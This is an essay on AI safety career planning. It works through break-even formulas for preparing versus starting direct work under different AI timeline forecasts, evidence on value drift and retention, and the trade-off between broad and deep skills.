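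The criterion about demand fits AI safety less well. People take more taxis when taxis get cheaper, but they don't file more tax returns when filing gets cheaper. Safety research could follow either pattern. The world could plausibly use far more of it, but donors, governments and AI companies pay for most of it and might respond to cheaper evaluations by hiring fewer people. The criteria are also partly about pay, which can differ a lot from impact. Todd thought, for example, that bespoke tea tastings in San Francisco would do well in an automated economy. He thought expertise in AI development would gain value too, but warned that using it increases the risks from AI.

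A skill that others find hard to learn will usually take you a long time too. Research judgement does well on all four criteria, but it may take years of feedback to acquire, and the standard rises as AI improves. Todd advised people to pursue deep expertise only if they can reach the front of a field fast enough and stay there. Coding has become easier to pick up with an AI tutor, so he thought spending a month or two on it may be worth more than before, even if spending years is worth less.

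Management falls somewhere in between. Great managers are rare, but a junior researcher can start practising this month by supervising a contractor or a few volunteers. She will have to explain what she wants, decide what matters most and check the results, which is also most of what she would do with a team of AI agents.

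## Whether to prepare first or start direct work now

Suppose a small nonprofit offers the software engineer a junior job on its testing team. She could take it, or she could study full time for a year and then apply for a better job. Whether the year of study is worthwhile depends on how many years her work will matter and how much she would have learned in the job.

### The break-even formula

Let T be her impact horizon, the number of years she expects her work to count, and let d be how many of those years she spends preparing. Let the work she could do today be worth 1 unit per year.

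If she prepares, she contributes nothing for d years and then 1 + p per year, where p is her gain from preparing. Her total is (T − d)(1 + p). If she starts now, she contributes 1 per year for the first d years and 1 + g per year afterwards, where g is what she gains by learning on the job. Her total is d + (T − d)(1 + g). Preparing gives the higher total if

p − g > d / (T − d)

The left side is how much more she improves by preparing than by working. The right side is the years she gives up divided by the years she has left to benefit.

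80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who spends one year preparing and is then 30 per cent more productive for the next four, and thinks that, roughly, she contributes more this way. Here T is 5 and d is 1, so the bar is 1/4, or 25 per cent. If the job would have taught her nothing, she contributes 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 by preparing and 5 by starting now, so preparing is slightly better. But if a year in the job would have made her 10 per cent more productive, starting now gives 1 + 4 × 1.1 = 5.4, which is better than preparing. A newcomer can easily improve by 10 per cent in her first year, so the example supports preparing first less strongly than it seems to.

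An earlier primer, 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, avoided this problem by measuring the 30 per cent "relative to whatever else you would have done". The figure is then roughly the net gain, p − g, which does exceed the threshold.

The table shows how large the net gain has to be for different horizons and lengths of preparation.

| Preparation | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 30 |
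|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 25% | 11% | 5% | 3% |
| 2 years | 200% | 67% | 25% | 11% | 7% |
| 5 years | never | never | 100% | 33% | 20% |

A year of study that teaches someone more than a job would is almost always worth it if her work will matter for the next thirty years. If it will matter for only three, that year has to make her 50% more productive. Five years of preparation, about the length of many doctorates, can't be worth it if her work stops mattering when she finishes.

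80,000 Hours also says that college can be worthwhile on a short horizon, since graduates earn around 50 per cent more than people who finished only high school. But a whole degree takes four years, and a 50 per cent gain makes up for four years without earnings only if the horizon is longer than twelve years. The case for finishing a degree is stronger. 80,000 Hours cites the economist Bryan Caplan's estimate that the final year of college raises earnings by roughly 30 per cent and each earlier year by only about 6 per cent, probably because employers reward the completed degree. So on a five-year horizon, it is reasonable for a student with one year left to finish, but starting a degree is hard to justify for someone who has just left school. Earnings are an imperfect guide to impact, but an AI safety employer may also care whether an applicant graduated.

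Short preparation needs to bring only a small gain to be worthwhile on any horizon. Three months of study needs to bring a net gain of only 9 per cent on a three-year horizon. Daniel Ziegler's six weeks needed to make him only a little over 2 per cent better on a five-year horizon, and he probably gained far more. The primer's advice for people who already have some work experience is to spend 20 to 200 hours (at most five weeks of full-time work) reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. Many people who think they must choose between starting now and two years of training could try this first.

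### When the horizon is uncertain

Few people know whether they have three years or thirty. Suppose the engineer thinks T is equally likely to be 3 or 20, and that two years of preparation would bring a net gain of 50 per cent. If T is 3, she gives up two years of work and gains half a year's worth in the remaining year, leaving her 1.5 years' worth behind. If T is 20, she gives up two years' worth and gains nine over the remaining 18, leaving her 7 ahead. On average, she is 2.75 years' worth of work ahead.

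Starting now does better only if a year of her work counts for more than about 4.7 times as much in the short case as in the long case (7 ÷ 1.5), or if she thinks the short case is more than 82 per cent likely. A year in the short case might well count for more, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem and governments will be less prepared, but 4.7 times is a lot more.

80,000 Hours suggests working out a horizon for each scenario and taking the average. Here the average is 11.5 years, which gives a bar of 21 per cent, the same as the full calculation. The shortcut sets the bar too high when preparation would outlast the short horizon. For five years of preparation, it gives a bar of 77 per cent, but the correct bar is 53 per cent. If AI overtakes her plans after three years, she has lost only three years of work, but the shortcut counts five.

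If the short case starts to look right after a year, she can also stop and apply for jobs with half the training. This makes courses that teach something useful every month safer than those where most of the benefit comes with the certificate at the end.

### What forecasters expect

Some people close to the technology think short timelines are likely. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Benjamin Todd said that many of the people with the best AI forecasting records had told him there could be a 10 per cent chance that AI would automate AI research that year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60 per cent by the end of 2028. Todd thinks that once this happens, each AI company could deploy the equivalent of about ten million researchers and might make five years of progress in one.

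Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, expects transformative AI to take longer. His median date in Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* was 2038. By transformative AI, he means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. He gave an 80 per cent chance that it would arrive between 3 and 100 years from then. He also cited Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

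Clark and Ord disagree partly because they are forecasting different events. AI might automate AI research some years before it doubles the rate of science. Forecasters also tend to be much less certain than their medians suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is a leading proponent of short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will take more than 25 years. In July, Ord told Wiblin, another host of the podcast, that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

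Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, which gives a 28 per cent chance of arrival in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after, and 24 per cent later still. If the engineer adopts this forecast, she might take her horizon in the four cases to be 2, 5, 9 and 20 years. Two years of preparation with a net gain of 50 per cent would then leave her worse off in the first two cases, which together have a 63 per cent chance. On average she would still come out about 1.1 years' worth of work ahead, because she gains so much in the last case. Accepting this forecast is therefore not enough reason to start now. She would also have to think that a year of her work in the early cases counts more than about 2.6 times as much as one in the later cases, which is easier to believe than a ratio of 4.7.

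Her horizon may extend beyond the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do). Ord treats that arrival as a deadline, since later events would probably disrupt any plan that had not yet produced results. Todd's primer assumes that unusually good opportunities will continue for one to ten years afterwards, while society is putting the technology to use. If AGI arrives in three to five years, that gives a horizon of 4 to 15 years. A year of preparation with a net gain of 30 per cent falls just short of the 33 per cent needed for a 4-year horizon, but easily exceeds the 7 per cent needed for a 15-year one.

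In his interview with Qureshi, Todd set out three scenarios for planning a career. In the fastest, AGI arrives by 2029. In the slowest, progress plateaus for decades, and the third falls between them. The primer explains why progress could plateau. Companies have improved AI by rapidly increasing their computing power and research staff, which takes an ever larger share of the economy, and Todd expects them to run into limits between about 2028 and 2032. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, progress will probably slow down a lot.

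If the engineer assumes horizons of 5, 10 and 30 years in the three scenarios, two years of preparation must bring a net gain of at least 67, 25 and 7 per cent respectively. If she considers the scenarios equally likely, the required gain is 15 per cent. Todd doesn't think everyone needs to bet on the fastest scenario.

Expert opinion on AI timelines can also change faster than anyone can finish a course. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) described recording a video about why so many experts' timelines had lengthened over the previous year, only for opinion to start swinging back before he published it. Someone who begins two years of training may see several such swings before she finishes, so she needs a plan that doesn't depend on the current median forecast.

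### When early work is worth more, and when it is worth less

The formula counts every year of work equally. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* explains why this is often wrong.

One reason to wait is what Ord called nearsightedness. The further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend ten years on one approach to making AI safe, then learn that another part of the problem mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. This seems reasonable in hindsight, because nobody had yet invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so a researcher in 2014 could not have tested her ideas on anything like them.

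Other kinds of work are worth more if they come early. Changing a field's direction helps more before people have spent years going the wrong way. Lasting improvements in someone's abilities are also worth more early, as in Ben-Porath's model. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the last minute won't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this last effect, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

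He concluded that people should first build up the movement and work out its direction, then acquire flexible resources such as money, influence and earning potential, and leave most specialist technical work until the danger was closer. At the time, surveyed experts gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI, 25 to 35 years away. His own median of 2038 is now about twelve years away. Researchers can also now experiment on capable models, so nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to put off technical research than it was in 2014.

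Recruiting people to the field is the clearest exception to counting every year of work equally. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of work later. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026) estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Suppose a community organiser's work grows in value by 20 per cent a year because the people she recruits go on to recruit others. Over a ten-year horizon, her first year's work becomes about five times as valuable. Two years of preparation would then have to bring a net gain of 57 per cent, rather than the 25 per cent the simple formula requires. This growth can't continue for ever, and Ord warned that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. For AI safety research, 80,000 Hours thinks the most important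 thing is how much people finish before AGI arrives, which is closer to the formula's assumption.

Someone's impact may also depend mostly on a short crisis. In March 2020, governments made decisions about COVID-19 within days that would normally have taken years. Some people who influenced those decisions had spent years writing pandemic plans. Others had no special preparation but held a useful post or knew the right officials, and acted quickly. AI policy could have months like that after a serious accident or during treaty negotiations.

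Whether an expected crisis is a reason to prepare first depends on when it comes. Suppose someone has a five-year horizon, with one crisis year in which her work counts ten times as much as usual. If the crisis comes in the fourth year, spending the first year preparing requires a net gain of only 8 per cent in her later work. If it comes in the first year, the required gain is 250 per cent, because she would miss the crisis while preparing. If it is equally likely in any of the five years, the required gain is 25 per cent, the same as if there were no crisis.

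She can do better than this by choosing preparation she could interrupt. A junior post in a ministry or a placement with a legislator puts her near the people who will make the decisions, and she could switch to urgent work within a day. A degree course on another continent might teach her more but leave her unable to help when it matters. She also has to keep her contacts and proposals up to date, since people change jobs and a proposal that officials ignored in spring may interest them by autumn.

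### The case for starting now

The best argument for starting direct work now is that a job that does good immediately can also build the career capital a person needs, as 80,000 Hours argued in 2017. If the job builds that capital at least as fast as preparation would, starting now is better even with AI timelines of forty years. So anyone with an offer of direct work should ask what the alternative would teach them that the job wouldn't before considering timelines.

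Early work is also more valuable because few people are doing it. The primer estimates that only a few thousand people work full time on the risks from advanced AI. As governments and companies spend more on the problem, each newcomer will probably add less. If this reduces the value of a person's work by 10 per cent a year, two years of preparation on a ten-year horizon must bring a net gain in her productivity of 41 per cent to break even, compared with 25 per cent without the decline. Ord accepts this point in his Forethought essay and thinks it sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

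People who worry about AI may also have more influence now than they will later. Forethought notes that many of them work at or with the leading AI companies. If AGI takes another twenty years, a government might be running the most important project, or a Chinese company might be ahead, and these connections would be much less useful. Preparation also helps only if the person then goes into direct work, which is not certain.

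### The case for preparing

Ord thinks people who work on AI risk may already be betting too heavily on transformative AI arriving soon. He used to believe he had no time to write another book, because a book takes about five years from planning to having an effect. But he sees only a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. That risk is a poor reason not to write a book that could have a large effect.

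The same reasoning applies to completing a doctorate, making a major career change, or rising through a large organisation. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be her best option about half the time after she accounts for AI timelines. He reasons that the best option is often several times better than the second best, so it can lose a good part of its value and remain ahead. His example of how much a slow project can achieve is Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he estimates that they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

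This is a good argument against ruling out slow projects but a weaker one for preparation. Ord was building something during those years, and most of his examples are direct work that takes a long time. A person who spends five years acquiring general credentials runs the same risk of being too late, but doesn't produce a book or an organisation in that time.

Better AI might strengthen the case for preparing. Todd's primer predicts that someone who knows what needs doing will be able to direct hundreds of AI workers, which would make her later years worth much more. If each later year counted twice as much as the first, the gain needed to justify a year of preparation on a five-year horizon would fall from 25 to 12.5 per cent. But this argument holds only if her skill complements AI, because if AI can do what she trained for, her later years could be worth less than her first.

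Long timelines also change what is worth learning. Ord expects that if AI transforms the world in 2028, it will happen under the same American president, with the same leading companies and similar technology. By 2035 all of these may have changed. Someone preparing for the 2030s should therefore be wary of tying her career capital to one company's internal methods or one administration's policies.

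### Why a student and a senior official should answer differently

Todd compared a new graduate with a senior government official to show how much people differ in what they can do now. Suppose the official's work is worth 10 a year and the graduate's is worth 1. Both have a five-year horizon and are considering a year of full-time study. The official is already near the top of her profession, so the year would bring her a net gain of perhaps 5 per cent. She would give up 10 and gain 0.5 in each of the remaining four years, for a total of 2. The graduate might double her productivity by studying and improve it by 40 per cent in an entry-level job, so her net gain from studying is 60 per cent. She would give up 1 and gain 2.4 over the same four years.

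An election could also remove the official from her position, and if she takes a year off, someone else will be present when ministers make decisions. She probably lacks knowledge of AI, but she can get much of it from a few dozen hours of reading and conversation without leaving her post.

In the earlier example with horizons of 3 and 20 years, starting now did better only if a year in the short case counted 4.7 times as much as a year in the long case. Two Forethought researchers estimated how valuable the future would be, provided AI doesn't take over, if AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Their estimates for 2027 were about 1 to 1.5 times those for 2045. If that is right, a person would have to reduce the risk of a takeover three to five times as much per year in the short case as in the long case to reach 4.7. An official who is already drafting AI rules might manage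 that, but a student who had barely learned the job by the end of the third year almost certainly couldn't.

The researchers called these figures guesses and said they might have reached a different ranking on another day. Their advice depends more on who can act soon. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can begin direct work immediately should probably concentrate on short timelines, while funders should look more towards 2035, because it takes time to find good uses for large sums of money. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord similarly recommended that people specialise in different timelines so that the field as a whole is ready for each. A student can prepare for the 2030s without neglecting the possibility of AGI in 2028, as long as enough other people are working on it.

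80,000 Hours' rule of thumb is that people under 24 should focus more on career capital, people over 30 should focus more on using the skills they have, and those in between could go either way. Age is only a rough guide to how much someone can already do. A 23-year-old who has published good research on AI safety may be ready to start direct work, while a 35-year-old who is moving from an unrelated field may need a year of training.

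The software engineer is closer to the official than to the student in that she can already do useful work. The nonprofit's testing team would probably teach her most of what she planned to study alone, with colleagues to point out her mistakes. She should take the offer unless the year of study would get her a job that she couldn't reach from this one.

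## Value drift and people who do not come back

If the software engineer turned the nonprofit down, she might never apply for a safety job again. Suppose she goes to a bank, planning to save for two years and come back, and five years later she is still there. She may have stopped caring much about the risks from AI, which is value drift. She may care as much as ever but have a mortgage and a partner who can't move to a city with safety jobs. Or she may have read more about the subject and concluded, for sound reasons, that she can do more good by preventing pandemics.

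People leave AI safety for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. A remote job with a decent salary might bring back someone with a mortgage, but it would do little for someone who has lost interest. Someone who has changed her mind for good reasons doesn't need a remedy. People who count drop-outs can rarely tell these cases apart, because they can usually observe only whether someone is still in the field.

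The best-known count is Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), which looks back at 38 people he had met during his first year in effective altruism, about five years earlier. All had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by running a local group or pledging to donate. Sixteen had a commitment roughly equivalent to giving away half their income, and the other 22 were more like 10 per cent donors. Nine of the first group and 8 of the second were still at their original level. That means 44 per cent and 64 per cent were not, although his text gives about 30 and 60 per cent.

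Most of those who left the more committed group became 10 per cent donors, and only about two of the 16 gave up altogether. For someone planning a career, the higher figure, which counts everyone who left the group, is still the relevant one, because a banker who gives away a tenth of her salary is doing some good but hasn't come back to direct work.

Savoie left out people he had lost touch with, who had probably dropped out more often. He didn't count switching between causes as drift, so his figures exclude some considered changes of mind. But he used "value drift" for both lost motivation and changed behaviour. Many of the people he asked mentioned life changes such as starting work, moving city, marrying or having children. One commenter objected that after she had a baby, other effective altruists kept assuming she no longer cared about having an impact. Much of the community's news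 about opportunities travels by word of mouth, so people who expect a parent to lose interest may stop telling her about them, and she then contributes less as a result.

### Why committed people stay longer

In 2020, 80,000 Hours looked at several other groups and found lower rates. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, held a weekend retreat for 69 people in 2014, and about 10 of them had dropped out six years later. Only one of the 24 speakers had dropped out, compared with about 20 per cent of the other attendees. 80,000 Hours also checked the roughly 27 people whose career changes it had rated most highly. None had dropped out, though only two years had passed on average.

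The speakers are a sample that makes retention look high, since 20 of the 24 were working at effective altruist organisations in 2020. Retention is lower in broader samples. In *EA Survey 2018*, Hurford estimated that roughly 60 per cent of effective altruists are still involved after four or five years. The estimate compares the roughly 1,500 people who took the community's survey in 2014 with the 885 people in the 2018 survey who said they had joined by 2014, who were not necessarily the same people. Someone who joined in 2013 but first took the survey in 2018 makes retention look better than it was, while someone who was still active but skipped the 2018 survey makes it look worse. When Hurford matched email addresses instead, only about 16 per cent remained, but many people had probably changed their address.

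Giving What We Can has a similar problem with its pledge to donate at least a tenth of one's income for life. *GWWC's 2023–2024 impact evaluation* reported that only about 30 per cent of pledgers were recording donations on its platform five years after they started. Members don't have to record their donations, and some say they still give without doing so. Even so, Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* concluded that people were abandoning the pledge faster than the organisation had thought.

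From the samples it had in 2020, 80,000 Hours guessed how many people would become less involved over five years:

- about 10 per cent of highly engaged people with strong social ties to the movement
- about 20 per cent of the 2,000 or so most engaged people
- about 30 per cent of enthusiasts without those ties
- about 40 per cent of people who had taken the pledge but did little else

It predicted that losses would slow after that. These guesses assumed the movement would carry on much as before, and they predate the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's biggest donors.

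The 10 per cent figure is a poor guide for someone who goes away to prepare. People in that group had friends and often colleagues who shared their aims, and many would have had to change jobs to drift. Someone who joins a bank immediately loses much of this. She should probably start from one of the higher figures, even if she is as committed as the speakers were.

Interviews with eighteen effective altruists for an undergraduate thesis support this. Fifteen said that losing contact with the community might make them or others leave. All three who said they had drifted worked in jobs unrelated to the movement's causes. They blamed burnout, conflict with other members, and a move away from a city with an active group. But nobody who had completely left took part, so the interviews mostly record what people who stayed believe about leaving. Most interviewees thought they were unlikely to drift,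 which is weak reassurance because most of the people Savoie spoke to had once been very confident too.

### Retention in AI safety

Most people who complete an AI safety fellowship seem to stay in the field. In 2024, MATS, which places fellows with research mentors, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), 78 per cent of those who replied were doing research on making AI systems behave as intended or on keeping them under control. Well over a third of these researchers were working independently, which may mean a short grant and no employer. The share of all alumni doing such research would be about 36 per cent if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, and about 90 per cent if they had all stayed.

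In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that around 80 per cent were working in AI safety. About 4.5 per cent were at frontier AI companies but not on safety teams. He warned that the 80 per cent figure was only rough, since he had judged by eye what counted as AI safety work and the profiles included some people still doing a fellowship.

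In late 2025, 123 alumni answered another survey. In its summary, MATS put the share working at AI safety organisations at 50 to 80 per cent or more, depending on the cohort, but its table shows 83 to 100 per cent. MATS also warned that successful alumni were more likely to reply. The survey therefore doesn't narrow the range much.

All these people trained inside the field, with mentors who could recommend them for jobs. None of the figures covers people who leave for a bank, a doctorate or a ministry and intend to come back. They probably come back at a lower rate, but nobody seems to have measured it.

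### Law students who planned to do public-interest work

The closest outside evidence comes from law schools, where researchers have studied "public interest drift" since the 1970s. Newman (2023) defines this as entering law school intending to do public-interest work, such as working at a nonprofit or as a public defender, and then moving into other areas of law. At Harvard in the 1980s, 70 per cent of new students said they wanted public-interest careers, but only 2 per cent planned to take such a job by their third year. At the University of Denver, the share fell from 33 to about 17 per cent. *Law Student Idealism and Job Choice* (Erlanger 1996) found that over half of new students at Wisconsin were interested in jobs with an element of social reform, while 13 per cent started out in legal aid, public defence or a nonprofit.

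Some of this fall comes from the questions themselves, because being interested in social reform is a much weaker commitment than taking one of a short list of jobs. New students may also exaggerate their idealism because it sounds better than wanting money. Data on first jobs also miss any lawyers who went back to public-interest work at 35.

Bliss (2018), in *From Idealists to Hired Guns?*, looked at how the change happens. He spent five years studying students at an elite law school and conducted 153 interviews, concentrating on students who had wanted public-interest jobs and then chose large firms. He found little support for the popular theory that first-year classes wear down students' ideals by teaching them to argue for any client. At the end of their first year, the students' views had hardly changed, and many still strongly disapproved of corporate law.

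Their original commitment had been sincere but vague, and they had made it sound firmer when they talked to like-minded classmates. When the large firms began recruiting, they applied as a precaution, without having decided to join one. To explain to interviewers why they wanted the job, they came up with new accounts of why they had gone to law school and what they hoped to do afterwards. In time, many came to believe these accounts.

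One of Savoie's commenters had also suggested that people first change what they do, and their values follow. If so, someone who leaves to prepare can't rely on noticing that her values are changing, because by then she may already have good reasons for staying where she is.

### How a temporary job becomes permanent

Spending often rises with income. Suppose that after two years at the bank the engineer has doubled her savings to $72,000, but has also doubled her spending to $6,000 a month. The savings were meant to make it easier for her to take a safety job, but they would still last only a year, and the job would now have to pay twice as much after tax to support her new way of life.

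Her colleagues will also affect what seems normal to her. If everyone around her sees a promotion as the obvious next step, she has to justify leaving but not staying. Long hours leave her less time for the friends who would find her original plan normal. After a few years she may think of herself as a banker who is interested in AI safety, and applying for a junior research job will feel like starting again.

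Debt can have a similar effect, though the evidence is mixed. Bliss reported that earlier quantitative studies found that debt does little to predict which law students drift. Ryan, in *Paying for Law School*, used survey data and reached the opposite conclusion. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because students who borrow heavily differ in other ways from those who don't. For example, someone who already expects to join a large firm may borrow more freely.

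Rothstein and Rouse, in *Constrained After College*, avoided much of this problem by studying a selective university that replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants in the early 2000s. They found that debt led graduates to choose substantially higher-paid jobs and made them less likely to take low-paid public-interest jobs.

An experiment at New York University's law school suggests that debt itself affects which jobs people take. Field (2009), in *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice*, studied students offered one of two aid packages by lottery. Under one, a student took out a loan, which the school would repay if she worked in public-interest law. Under the other, the school paid her tuition from the start, and she had to pay it back if she worked elsewhere. The packages were worth the same amount, yet the students whose tuition was paid upfront went into public-interest law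 more often. Someone who plans to borrow for a master's degree and then take a modest nonprofit salary may therefore feel differently about that salary once she is in debt.

### Adding the chance of return to the sum

The earlier break-even formula, with a horizon of T years and d years of preparation, assumed that everyone who prepares then does direct work. Let r be the probability that she does. Preparing now has an expected value of r(T − d)(1 + p), where p is her gain from preparing. Starting now is still worth d + (T − d)(1 + g), where g is what she gains by learning on the job. Preparing is better only if

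r > [d + (T − d)(1 + g)] / [(T − d)(1 + p)]

In 80,000 Hours' example, one year of preparation brings a 30 per cent gain on a five-year horizon. If the person would have learned nothing by taking the job straight away, preparing comes out ahead by only 5.2 to 5. For preparing to be at least as good, the probability of returning, r, has to be at least 5 ÷ 5.2, or about 96 per cent, so a one in 20 chance of not returning is enough to make it the worse choice.

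Preparation that raises productivity more can be worthwhile even with a higher risk that the person never returns to safety work. Suppose someone has a ten-year horizon, and two years of preparation would double her productivity, while two years in a safety job would raise it by 20 per cent. Starting the job now gives the equivalent of 11.6 years of work at her current productivity. Preparing first gives 16 if she returns, so it has the higher expected output only if the chance that she returns is above about 73 per cent.

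We can compare these limits with the drop-out figures by assuming that people leave at a constant yearly rate. The lowest rate below is 80,000 Hours' guess for highly engaged people with strong social ties, and the highest is the overall rate in Savoie's sample.

| Share who leave within five years | Return after one year (96% needed) | Return after two years (73% needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 96% |
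| 30% | 93% | 87% |
| 55% | 85% | 72% |

The year of preparation in the first example is worthwhile only at the lowest rate. The two years in the second example are worthwhile at the two lower rates and almost exactly break even at Savoie's. If people are most likely to leave soon after a big life change, as several of these samples suggest, the return rates for short preparation should be lower than the table shows.

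Two assumptions in the formula favour starting now. The first is that direct workers never leave. If 10 per cent of them have left by the time she would have finished preparing, the limits fall to about 88 and 67 per cent. Burnout in a badly run nonprofit could make the share who leave much higher.

The other assumption is that people who don't return contribute nothing. If a banker's donations are worth 0.3 a year on the same scale, the limit falls from 73 to 68 per cent in the ten-year example, but only from 96 to 95 per cent in the five-year one. Someone who stays at an AI company doing capabilities work might have a negative effect. At −0.3 a year, the ten-year limit rises to 76 per cent.

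### Safeguards

Most proposed safeguards are based on the finding that engaged people stay longer. This doesn't show that engagement keeps people from leaving, since the people who already cared most may also be the ones who volunteer and make friends in the field. Nobody has tested any of these safeguards in a randomized trial.

Keeping friends in the field has the best evidence behind it. Interviewees mentioned community more than anything else. Friends would help someone whose motivation is slipping, and because they also hear about jobs, they would help someone whose values haven't changed. Volunteering has the further advantage, as Savoie pointed out, that people who have worked alongside someone for months don't need to see a degree to know that she is hard-working and capable. A few hours a week helping to test models could keep the engineer's skills up to date and give her a reference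 for when she returns.

Donations are easier to protect than careers. Savoie recommended putting money into a donor-advised fund, from which it can go only to charity, instead of saving it to donate later. This protects the money if the donor loses interest, but it doesn't bring her back, and she can't use the money to pay rent while she looks for a safety job. Someone preparing for direct work should probably build up savings to live on first. The pledge figures are also a reason not to expect too much from promises. Giving What We Can found that people who tried a temporary pledge first were much more likely to keep the lifelong one, but these may simply be people who think carefully before they commit.

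Setting a review date most directly addresses the pattern Bliss saw, in which his students took a series of small steps that each seemed easy to reverse. Before starting at the bank, the engineer could choose a date, write down what she expects to have learned by then and what would justify staying longer, and ask a friend in AI safety to go through it with her. She should also apply for a few safety jobs before that date, because an actual offer is harder to dismiss than a vague plan.

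Savoie also suggested building career capital that is hard to use for anything else, such as a degree in development economics instead of economics. This gives up some flexibility but can be worth it. In the ten-year example, broad preparation that doubles her productivity and leaves a 72 per cent chance that she returns is worth about 11.5, while narrower preparation that raises her productivity by 80 per cent and leaves an 85 per cent chance is worth about 12.2.

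A person who guards against value drift may also stop herself from learning. Her present values might be mistaken, or AI safety might turn out not to need her. Two of the eighteen thesis interviewees said they deliberately welcomed changes in their values for this reason. Half of the eighteen had changed cause and were still trying to do good.

This is a serious objection to specialist degrees and to spending time only with people who agree with you. It has less force against low spending, savings and a review date, which make it easier to return without making it harder to do something else. The review needs a way to tell a considered change of mind from a convenient one. Being sincere isn't enough to show which it is, since Bliss's students were sincere. The engineer could ask whether her new reasons would have persuaded her before she took the job, and whether they would still persuade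 her if the bank paid no more than the nonprofit.

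## What research on careers shows about breadth and depth

A specialist degree may make someone more likely to return to AI safety, but it also affects how good she becomes at the work and who will want to hire her. There are good theoretical reasons to expect both deep and broad training to help a career, and some of the main studies seem at first to contradict each other.

### Why depth can pay

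People who concentrate on one subject learn to see it differently. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) cites research from 1982 in which expert physicists sorted physics problems by their underlying principle, while novices sorted them by features mentioned in the question.

Specialising also becomes harder to avoid as a field grows. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argues that because nobody is born knowing what earlier generations discovered, newcomers have to study for longer or learn a narrower part of the field as knowledge accumulates. *As Science Evolves* gives the arithmetic for a person who has time to learn a fixed number of papers. The share of the literature she knows shrinks as the literature grows, and at 5 per cent growth a year it halves about every 14 years.

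Jones looked for these effects in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the age at first invention rose by about eight months a decade. Among solo inventors, the chance of switching technical fields between consecutive patents fell by about 6 per cent a decade.

Team size varied widely across fields, but training time hardly varied. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices had 1.41, yet inventors in almost every field got their first patent at about age 29. Jones argues that if one field demanded many more years of study for the same income, people would choose other fields, so training times even out and people in fields with more to learn specialize more narrowly.

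Specialists need each other. Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. According to an account that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. His skill was valuable because it was both rare and deep.

### Why breadth can pay

Breadth is useful in Jones's model too, because people who know more have more ideas, but breadth takes longer to acquire in a deep field. Many new ideas combine existing ones, so someone who knows two fields can try combinations that a specialist would miss.

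Expertise can also turn into habit. In an experiment that Abraham Luchins published in 1942, participants solved five problems with the same method, then got more problems that had a much simpler solution. None of the participants who got no warning found it, but over 60 per cent of those he warned to be careful after the first five problems did.

Some work needs several skills at once, and the economist Edward Lazear modelled this in two ways. In his model of entrepreneurs, each person has two skills, x₁ and x₂. An employee earns the larger of the two, because colleagues do the rest, while a founder needs both skills and earns λ times the smaller, where λ is how well the market rewards founders. In his skill-weights model, every job uses the same skills in different proportions. A worker produces wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂, where w is the weight her job puts on the first skill.

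Suppose the software engineer scores 9 at technical work and 3 at managing people, her colleague scores 6 at both, and λ is 1.4.

| Job | Engineer (9 and 3) | Colleague (6 and 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Purely technical | 9 | 6 |
| Three-quarters technical | 7.5 | 6 |
| Half technical, half management | 6 | 6 |
| One-quarter technical | 4.5 | 6 |
| Founding an organisation | 4.2 | 8.4 |

If jobs are plentiful, the engineer can pick a technical one and ignore the bottom of the table. If only two or three organisations are hiring, she may have to take whatever mix of work they offer, and her colleague's breadth protects him against a bad match. As a founder, she could look for a partner who manages well, though they would have to share what they earn.

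Breadth can also help by keeping options open. Suppose a researcher must choose between two areas that are equally likely to be the important one, and she will learn which it is after a year. Her work is worth 10 a year in the right area and 2 in the wrong one. If she specialises at once and guesses right, her first five years are worth 50. If she guesses wrong and needs another year to retrain, they are worth 34 (two years at 2, then three at 10). The average is 42. If she splits her first year between the areas, that year might be worth 4, the next 7 while she catches up in the right area, and the other three 10 each. The total is then 41, slightly less than the average from specialising at once.

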